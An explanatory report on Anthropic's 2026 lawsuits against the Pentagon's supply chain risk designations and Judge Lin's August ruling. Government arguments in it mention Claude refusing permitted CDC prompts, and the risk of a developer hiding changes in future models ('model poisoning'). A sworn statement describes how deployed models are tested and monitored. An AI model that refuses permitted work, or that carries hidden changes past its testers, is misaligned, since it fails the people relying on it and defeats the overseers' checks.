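# How the Trump administration and Anthropic responded to the August 2026 ruling on the Pentagon's ban

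## The dispute before August 2026

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn patterns from very large collections of text and can then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. In 2026 the company and the Trump administration went to court over the terms on which the US military could use Claude. Anthropic had supplied its models to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) under contracts that prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. This designation is a formal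 finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, and it lets the government exclude them from contracts.

On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had punished Anthropic illegally. But Hegseth had made a second designation under another law, and an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation four weeks later.

### What Anthropic sold, and on what terms

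US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a software contractor with systems on the government's classified networks. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that could, for example, analyze documents marked Top Secret. Lin gives this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), and the government did not contest it. The Pentagon's security agency had also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

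The largest contract came in July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes, some of them fine-tuned on the Pentagon's data. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates and the Pentagon uses to organize intelligence and other data.

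The two restrictions were part of Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms that customers accept to use the model. Anthropic had already loosened the policy considerably for the military. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects a target, decides that the conditions for attack exist and fires, all without a person. Anthropic could not technically enforce either ban or see how the Pentagon used the model.

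On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that lawmakers had never considered, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could kill people.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the internal platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. Pentagon officials asked for an "all lawful uses" term, which would let the Pentagon and its contractors use a model for anything the law allows. They reasoned that Congress and the courts already set limits on the military, and that a vendor should not add its own. Hegseth made this general policy on 9 January 2026, when he instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

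The Pentagon also had a practical worry about depending on a supplier's consent. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's main negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this objection to press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before any sanction that the company had no objection to that use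 of Claude.

The lawsuits concern what the government did beyond changing its supplier. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. During months of emails with Michael about possible contract language, Amodei had offered more than once to help it switch from Claude.

### From the ultimatum to the removal order

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude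 without the restrictions. Lin later found the two threats hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

On 26 February, Anthropic publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed the work Claude already did for the military, including intelligence analysis and simulation. He accepted that military decisions belong to the government, but said the company could not "in good conscience" grant this access.

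President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He went further than his Tuesday threat, writing that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, this would have barred a defense contractor from using Claude in a customer service chatbot.

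The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform that same Friday. Other civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, followed within days.

Michael afterwards wrote a four-page memorandum, dated 2 March, arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received two letters about it on 4 March, the same day that Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while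 Bot Mutiny, drawing on the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

### Two laws and two lawsuits

The two letters of 4 March relied on different laws. The first designation used 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law from about 2010 that Congress wrote with foreign sabotage of military computer systems in mind. The second used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which other agencies can also use.

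The laws are similar, but their differences later became important. Under § 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a national security system. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "manipulate" an information technology product, and does not require that person to be an adversary. Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The 2018 law also gives the supplier a right to notice and a chance to respond before the exclusion, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, as Hegseth claimed. In that case, the notice may come later.

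Anthropic sued twice because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review exclusions under the 2018 law. A company challenges such an exclusion by filing a petition for review directly with that court, without first going before a trial judge. Section 3252 has no comparable rule, so Anthropic could challenge the first designation in a federal trial court, together with the presidential directive and Hegseth's post.

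| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What the government may exclude | A supplier's products from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | A supplier of covered information technology from an agency's contracts, and from subcontracts on work for that agency |
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
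| Who reviews it | A single district judge, then the Ninth Circuit on appeal | Three appeals judges; no other court may review it first |

On this reading, neither law supports a government-wide ban or a ban on unrelated business with defense contractors. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) similarly told customers on 5 March that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of them could carry on as before. He also announced that Anthropic would go to court, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

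### The March injunction

In San Francisco, Anthropic asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops the other side from acting while the case is undecided. To get one, Anthropic had to show that it would probably win, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime (harm that money could not later compensate for), and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favored an order.

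At the hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had made itself untrustworthy by trying to restrict the military's use of its models, not by openly disagreeing with the Pentagon. They also said the company could in theory update Claude in a way that endangered national security, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Under questioning, the government's counsel conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and, when Lin asked why he had announced it, replied, "I don't know." Counsel also knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change a model without the Pentagon's consent, and an audit of that question was still under way three weeks after the designation.

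Lin granted the injunction on 26 March. She found that Anthropic would probably win on several separate grounds:

- The government had probably retaliated against speech that the First Amendment protects. Michael's own memorandum gave the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the designation.
- It had probably denied Anthropic due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure, because the company had no notice of the facts against it and no chance to answer them.
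- The first designation probably broke § 3252 and was "arbitrary and capricious", the standard phrase for an agency decision without a reasoned basis. A supplier that openly insists on contract limits is not thereby a likely saboteur, in Lin's view, and nothing in the file showed which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment in this case came from Michael, who had led many of the contract negotiations with Anthropic.

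To show harm, Anthropic had evidence that three deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed when they were close to signing, and that over a hundred business customers had written to express doubts. Its chief financial officer estimated that the ban could reduce 2026 revenue by anywhere from hundreds of millions to several billion dollars, depending on how broadly customers read it.

The injunction covered the Pentagon and 16 other agencies. It blocked the presidential directive, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation, but it left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported. Lin delayed her order for seven days so the government could seek emergency relief from a higher court.

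The Justice Department filed a notice of appeal on 2 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026), and the case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. But the department never asked for an emergency stay, a court order that suspends a ruling or a government action while a case continues. The injunction therefore took effect when the seven days ended. Both sides later asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the Washington court had ruled.

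### The refusal of a stay in Washington

In the Washington case, Anthropic asked for a stay to suspend the second designation. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao applied the test for a stay, which is close to the one for an injunction. Federal appeals courts normally decide cases in panels of three. The losing side can ask for rehearing en banc, a new hearing by all the court's active judges. A decision formally takes effect only when the court issues its mandate.

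The D.C. Circuit panel refused the stay on 8 April. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult", left them open, and decided the motion on the balance of harms alone. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable loss, but said it was mainly financial and cited Amodei's assurance to customers as a reason to doubt its size. They weighed this loss against the burden of having judges manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict." They thought a stay would force the Pentagon to prolong its dealings with a supplier it no longer wanted.

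Lin had seen no such burden because her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The two courts' orders differed largely because they disagreed about how much a win for Anthropic would burden the government. The refusal was not a ruling that the second designation was lawful.

The second designation stayed in force, which in practice gave the Pentagon most of what it needed. The Pentagon had already used it to cancel its contracts with Anthropic, begin removing Claude and tell contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Those contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. The injunction had lifted the presidential directive for the civilian agencies it covered.

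Parts of the government were seeking to work with Anthropic in the same weeks. On 7 April, the day before the panel's order, the company announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to deploy Mythos.

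The judges did agree to speed up the Washington case. They heard argument on 19 May, when Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's judgment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 19 March the Pentagon had sent Anthropic a supplementary notice with the materials behind the designation, and Anthropic used them to ask the Pentagon to reconsider. Hegseth refused on 3 June. On 24 June the court combined a second Anthropic petition with the first and called for more briefs, the last due on 3 August, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

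In San Francisco, both sides asked Lin for summary judgment, which lets a judge resolve a claim without a trial when the facts that matter are not in dispute. By then the government had handed over the administrative record, the documents on which the agency based its decision. Apart from Michael's four pages, the record held very little to explain why Anthropic was a risk.

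## What the August ruling decided and ordered

Lin heard both sides on 30 July 2026 and ruled on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied the company a fair procedure and broken procurement law. She struck down the first designation and permanently barred federal agencies from carrying out the presidential directive. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, and she had no power over the second designation.

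### The government's case at the July hearing

Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reported the hearing live for the legal news site Lawfare. Lin began by telling the lawyers that the record looked much as it had in March and that the government's position had, if anything, got worse. She understood the government to be claiming that Anthropic's criticism in the press had destroyed trust, and that this loss of trust justified treating the company as an enemy. She found that troubling and asked whether it was really the government's position.

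James Harlow, for the Justice Department, replied that the government had more specific reasons, starting with the nature of the product. The Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that it was built to specification, he said, but an AI model is too large and opaque for anyone to check that way, and its developer has privileged access to it. He argued that Anthropic could adopt a new policy and train it into the next version of Claude without telling anyone. Because the Pentagon needs the latest models, the same worry returns with every update. Lin asked whether a drone maker could also hide a self-destruct function in one shipment. Harlow answered that AI differs even from ordinary software because the buyer cannot look inside it in the same way.

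Harlow then gave the reasons for distrusting Anthropic in particular. The company had refused the "all lawful uses" term. One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Harlow considered such questions outside a supplier's role and thought they suggested that Anthropic might build its moral judgments into a later model. Michael also had doubts about how the company safeguarded classified details. Anthropic had made the negotiations public, and an internal message had expressed hostility to the Pentagon's leaders. Harlow argued that the First Amendment allows officials to treat speech as evidence of intent.

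He also pointed to a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude refused some prompts that the agency needed for permitted work. He argued that a similar refusal in a military setting could endanger troops and civilians, and that judges should defer to Hegseth because Hegseth was responsible for preventing it.

Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, answered that every leading AI company sells opaque models and has privileged access to them. He added that a real saboteur would be unlikely to start a public fight over usage limits, and would instead promise the Pentagon anything it wanted and then carry out the sabotage.

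To test the limits of the argument from trust, Lin also asked whether the government would violate the First Amendment if it canceled the defense contracts of everyone who had ever criticized the president, on the ground that such people might be anti-American. Harlow said the answer would depend on the facts the government could present.

### Retaliation for speech

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its activity, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing that activity, and that the activity was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. On summary judgment, Lin could rule for Anthropic only if no reasonable factfinder could side with the government on the facts that mattered.

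The government argued that the case involved no speech, only a negotiation over contract terms. Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected this in her August order. Amodei had published a long essay in January that discussed AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, spoken to the *New York Times* about the same subjects in February, and then publicly explained why Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms. Lin considered these statements speech on a matter of public concern, and cited Supreme Court decisions holding that contract talks can raise such matters.

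The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage others from speaking. A group of 38 people working in AI told Lin that the measures were chilling professional debate about the technology's risks. Trade associations said the contractors they represent feared similar treatment.

Lin relied mostly on what officials had written to judge their motive. In a post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of "corporate virtue-signaling", while Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Both men said the company had tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, since the private emails had been respectful throughout. She also saw little reason, other than to make an example of the company, to announce the punishment on social media before anyone had begun the formal findings.

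Her reading of "strong-arm" is debatable, because Trump complained in the same sentence that Anthropic wanted to force its terms of service on the Pentagon. Michael's memorandum also mixes objections to Anthropic's terms with an objection to its speech. He wrote that the risk rose as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations, fought the Pentagon through the press and then questioned how the military had used Claude. Only the complaint about the press clearly concerns public speech, but speech need not be the only motive, and Michael cited it in the official justification.

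The mixed motives mattered more at the next step, where the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway. It argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. Anthropic, after all, had campaigned for AI safety for years and had not been penalized until it turned down the terms. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February fits this account, since he threatened to impose the designation if the company would not sign.

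Lin gave two main reasons for rejecting it. First, the government's own lawyers had written that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's [the Department of War's] contractual rights". If that was the fear, she reasoned, Anthropic could not have removed it by signing. Second, the company had worked under the two restrictions for two years while the government praised it and raised its clearances. In June 2025, for example, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration had approved Claude at the highest security levels for unclassified cloud work. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute had reached the press.

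The government replied that if speech had been the problem, the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements. Lin thought the record showed that officials were quietly working toward a deal by email while their superiors punished the company in public, and that the Pentagon might well have signed one afterwards.

### The more lenient test

The Justice Department also wanted Lin to apply a test more favorable to the government. Under *Pickering*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision, the government may limit what its employees say if its interest in running its operations outweighs their interest in speaking. Courts have extended this test to some contractors. Lin held that the test covers ordinary contract decisions, such as ending a contract, and that a government-wide ban and an order to unrelated businesses went far beyond these.

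Lin added that the government would lose under *Pickering* too. Its measures reached agencies with no role in national security and companies with no military work, and it had offered no evidence that national security required anything so broad. Officials had also acted as if they did not believe Anthropic was dangerous. She cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's "very close" email and the later talks about Mythos. By mid-April, according to press reports in the record, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA had begun to deploy it alongside the National Security Agency. The government submitted no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it suspected of planning sabotage.

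At the hearing, Lin had asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude. According to Parloff, Harlow objected that the answer involved sensitive information and later events, said he was not authorized to answer that day, and asked for a week to respond. His point about timing was fair, because what agencies did with a new model in April is weaker evidence of what Hegseth believed on 3 March than an email Michael sent the next morning. Mythos was also only part of the evidence Lin used.

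### Due process

Due process applies only when the government takes away a protected interest. Anthropic relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine to show that it had one. Under that doctrine, the government takes away a protected interest when it attacks someone's reputation and the attack comes with the loss of a legal right or benefit. Lin then had to weigh the company's interest, the risk that the procedure would produce a mistake, and the government's interest in avoiding a fuller procedure.

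Lin found the stigma in the designation itself, which officially labeled Anthropic an "adversary" of the United States, and the loss in the company's exclusion from competing for government work. She drew on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. The government argued that Anthropic could hardly have suffered any stigma because its revenue had grown during the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company at the time.

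The risk of a mistake depended on how the Pentagon actually receives Claude. Michael's memorandum assumed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads the company's public sector business, described in a sworn statement why it could not:

1. Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
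3. Once the Pentagon has deployed the model, it stays fixed. Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. Claude Gov does contain a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot affect the model.
4. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which goes through the same testing and approval before it replaces the old one.

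The government offered no evidence against this. By the summer, its lawyers were writing that Anthropic's access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern." Lin took this as a concession that the main danger in Michael's memorandum was unfounded. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

That left the possibility that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. The government gave Lin no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a hidden change, so she did not have to decide how well they would catch one. The government also did not claim that its audit of the existing models had found anything wrong. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it had time to raise its concerns with Anthropic before acting.

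The government said Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or go to court after the sanctions began. Lin accepted that a later hearing is sometimes enough, for instance when officials must freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it, but she saw no comparable urgency here. Section 3252, the procurement law behind the first designation, lets the Pentagon withhold information in some cases. Lin wrote that secrecy could not explain the lack of notice, because the government had filed its entire record on the public docket. In her view, Anthropic should have received the unclassified material and a chance to answer it in writing before the sanctions began.

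### The Administrative Procedure Act

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside a federal agency's action if the agency exceeded its legal authority, skipped a required procedure or acted arbitrarily and capriciously. Under this law, judges normally defer considerably to agencies and base their review on the documents the agency had when it acted.

Lin held that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic was a final order and an unlawful one. This was the easiest part of the ruling. The government's lawyers agreed that no statute allowed the ban, but argued that Hegseth therefore could not have meant it as a real order and that Lin had nothing to review. However, Hegseth had never withdrawn the post announcing it, and several law firms had warned clients about it. The Pentagon could also have enforced the ban without saying so, by giving no further work to contractors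 who ignored it.

The first designation raised the harder question of what "supply chain risk" means. Michael had written that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this met the definition in § 3252. Lin read the law as directed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and saw no connection with terms that a supplier defends openly. In court, the government instead predicted that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. It said that the Pentagon had special expertise in such predictions and that they deserved the greatest possible deference.

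Lin was willing to assume that much deference and still ruled against the Pentagon, because she found no "articulable basis" for suspecting Anthropic of planning sabotage. Many technology suppliers could slip something harmful into an update. Anthropic differed from them only in asking questions and publicly explaining its refusal. If that made a company an adversary, Hegseth could exclude anyone he found too difficult to trust, and the limits Congress wrote into § 3252 would have no effect.

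She also answered the government's specific examples. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The record did not describe what the executive had asked about the military operation or show that Anthropic had tried to stop it. *The Information*, a technology news site, had published the hostile internal message on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, so it could not have influenced his decision.

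The Pentagon had also skipped steps that § 3252 requires. Before a designation, the secretary must tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures. The obvious alternative was to remove Claude through ordinary procurement, and Anthropic had offered to help. The government objected that the company might then return as a subcontractor, but Michael had not raised this in his memorandum, and existing rules restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

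Michael said he wrote the risk assessment himself because reorganizations in 2025 had moved this work to his office for AI. He did not say that the Pentagon had changed the regulation that assigns it to the under secretary for intelligence. The government called all of this harmless error. Lin disagreed because Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

Finally, Lin concluded that the official reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael's memorandum is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. The supporting documents all date from that Monday and Tuesday or from the lawsuit, except for a vendor's report of 26 February, in which Lin found no evidence of the alleged risks. The government cited a Supreme Court case that allowed officials to favor an outcome before they study it. Lin replied that the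 agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering.

The government's reasons had also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning." This counts heavily against the government because the argument Harlow made best in July, about hidden changes to future models, had been a secondary point in the document meant to justify the designation.

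The civilian agencies lost under another provision of the same law, 5 U.S.C. § 558, which forbids agencies to impose sanctions or issue orders without legal authority. They argued that they had only been choosing among optional software products, which they called "internal IT housekeeping." Lin rejected that description because the agencies had announced, often within hours, that they were cutting off Claude because the president had told them to.

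### The claims Anthropic lost

Anthropic had also argued that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. To win that argument, it had to show that neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution could support the directive. Lin ruled that it had not. The company had mentioned four procurement laws in passing, along with Congress's control of spending. But the Supreme Court has held that exceeding a statute does not by itself make a president's act unconstitutional, and Anthropic had not ruled out some background constitutional authority.

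Lin held that the agencies could not carry out the directive because it punished speech and gave Anthropic no hearing. The August ruling does not bar every presidential order to drop a supplier.

Anthropic also lost some claims against particular agencies. Its § 558 claim failed against five that had taken steps to comply with the directive, because the record did not show that they had reached a final decision, which § 558 requires. Those five agencies still lost on the constitutional claims. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against four others.

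| Claim | Judgment for Anthropic against | Judgment for the government |
|---|---|---|
| First Amendment retaliation; due process | The Pentagon and 13 civilian agencies | Executive Office of the President, Federal Reserve Board, Social Security Administration, National Endowment for the Arts |
| First designation and Hegseth's post | The Pentagon and Hegseth | None |
| Orders to stop using Claude (§ 558) | The Pentagon, Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, General Services Administration, Office of Personnel Management, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Federal Housing Finance Agency | Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA, and the four bodies in the first row |
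| Directive exceeded presidential power | None | All defendants |

### What the government may no longer do

Lin put the relief in a separate order on the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she did the following:

- She declared that the government's actions had violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act.
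- She permanently forbade the government to implement, enforce or give effect to the directives.
- She vacated the first designation, which means that it no longer has any legal force, and sent the matter back to the Pentagon.
- She set aside Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the steps that other agencies had taken to carry out the presidential directive.

The ruling sent the designation back to the Pentagon, which could issue a new one. At the hearing, Harlow had predicted that the Pentagon would correct any defects and reach the same decision, while Mongan saw no lawful way for it to do so. Lin had held that an open dispute over contract terms does not meet the definition in § 3252, so the Pentagon would need grounds for suspecting sabotage as well as better paperwork.

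The government had wanted Lin to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon fixed it. Courts sometimes allow this, depending on how serious the errors are and how much disruption canceling the decision would cause. Lin considered the errors serious. Her March injunction had already suspended the designation for five months, and the government could not point to any harm from the suspension.

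The government also argued that canceling the designation would make an injunction unnecessary. Lin wrote that canceling it would not stop agencies from returning to the presidential directive, which the government was still defending in court. She rejected an objection that she could not issue a declaration against the president. Anthropic had not sued him, and the relief applied to the agencies that would have to carry out his instructions.

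The orders took effect immediately. Lin refused the seven-day delay she had allowed in March because the government had obeyed the earlier injunction for months without identifying any harm from it.

### What the ruling left alone

As in March, the Pentagon could still replace Claude. Lin wrote that her order did not prevent agencies from lawfully ending their contracts with Anthropic.

The Pentagon's freedom to buy elsewhere had helped Anthropic's case because it made the designation look unnecessary. An agency may therefore drop Claude because it wants a cheaper product or a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses", but not to carry out the directive or to punish the company's speech. This limit may be hard to enforce. Harlow maintained that agencies can end ordinary contracts without giving a reason, and Anthropic would have to prove an unlawful motive again.

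Harlow told Lin in July that the Pentagon was still winding down its use of Claude and expected to finish by 30 September. According to Mongan, most other agencies had kept working with Anthropic. Two had paused contracts, and he knew of none that had canceled one since the March injunction.

The second designation stayed in force because only the D.C. Circuit could review it, and that court had not yet ruled. Both designations arose from the same dispute, so much of the judge's reasoning about speech and fair procedure was also relevant to the second. But the D.C. Circuit did not have to follow a trial court in California, and four weeks later it reached the opposite conclusion on both points. The August ruling changed little at first, because the March injunction had already lifted the directive and the second designation still applied at the Pentagon.

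## How the White House, the Justice Department and other agencies responded

Lin issued her order on a Thursday night, and at first only Anthropic commented. A spokesperson said the company was "pleased the court has ruled that this supply chain risk designation was unlawful" and remained focused on "working productively with the government" on national security, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The statement was much milder than the lawsuit Anthropic filed in March, which accused the administration of an "unlawful campaign of retaliation". Anthropic had practical reasons to be conciliatory. The Washington case was still pending, civilian agencies were using its models, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

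The White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the Pentagon did not immediately respond either. Neither Michigan Public nor Axios quoted a reaction from the Justice Department, whose lawyers had defended the measures in court. Both outlets expected the government to fight the ruling.

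### Whether the government appealed

No record has been found of the government appealing the August ruling or asking the Ninth Circuit to stay it, though it may have done so. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case mentions no appeal of the August ruling, but it was last updated on 19 October, when the government probably still had a week left to appeal.

When the federal government is a party, the losing side normally has 60 days from the entry of judgment to file a notice of appeal. The court closed this case on 27 August, so the deadline was about 26 October. If the government asked Lin within 28 days to amend her judgment, the 60 days would restart when she ruled on the request. A court can also grant a short extension for good reason.

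The open case between the two sides in the Ninth Circuit is the appeal that the government filed in April against the March injunction. On 22 April the government asked the court to pause the appeal, arguing that it overlapped in law and fact with the lawsuit in Washington, where the court had already scheduled oral argument. The Ninth Circuit agreed on 27 April because a decision in Washington might "narrow the issues presented" to it, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026).

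The Ninth Circuit also told the government to file a motion within 21 days of the end of the D.C. Circuit case, asking for whatever relief it then considered appropriate. That deadline would have been 16 October if counted from the September ruling, but the 21 days may not have started, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November.

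The government's April appeal concerns a temporary order that Lin has since replaced with a permanent injunction, and appeals courts usually dismiss such appeals as moot. The government would need to file a new notice of appeal to challenge the permanent injunction.

The government could repeat the argument from its summary judgment papers that Anthropic needed no injunction because the company was still speaking freely, its valuation had risen and it had not lost its federal contracts. Lin answered that all of this reflected the protection of her March order. She did not decide whether a rule the Supreme Court suggested in 2010 applies to a case that mixes constitutional and statutory claims. Under that rule, a judge should not add an injunction when canceling an agency's action is enough to repair the harm. Lin assumed that the rule might apply and found that Anthropic needed the injunction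 anyway. After 25 September, the government could also cite an appeals court that had rejected similar claims about the second designation.

A stay would be harder to get because the government would have to show that it was suffering serious harm during the appeal. It had not asked for an emergency stay in April or identified any harm from the March injunction.

Anthropic had uncontested evidence of what it would lose if the government's measures came back. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in August that the company expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. But that estimate covers all the measures, including the second designation, which was already in force, so a stay of the August ruling would have added only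 part of that loss.

### The presidential directive after August

For most civilian agencies, the August ruling made permanent a prohibition that had been in effect since early April. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* had barred them, their officers and employees, and anyone acting together with them from "implementing, applying, or enforcing in any manner" the measures that Anthropic challenged. The Energy Department, one of the agencies that had cut off Claude in response to the directive, posted the order on its website.

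Just after the ruling, TechSpot reported that federal agencies other than the Pentagon were still using Anthropic's products, including its newest models, Fable and Mythos. That agrees with what Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, had told Lin in July.

It is harder to establish which agencies stopped using Claude and then came back. The clearest case is NASA, which took steps to comply with the directive but was reportedly deploying Mythos by mid-April. The March injunction only prevented NASA from carrying out the directive and did not require it to deploy the model, so the agency must have wanted Mythos for its own reasons.

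The same may not be true of every agency that kept its contract, since some may have kept Claude only because Lin had suspended the instruction to drop it. During the lawsuit, the government argued that it had already stopped the conduct Anthropic complained of, but it refused to agree to an order that would make the change binding, so Lin was not convinced that the agencies would leave Anthropic alone without an injunction.

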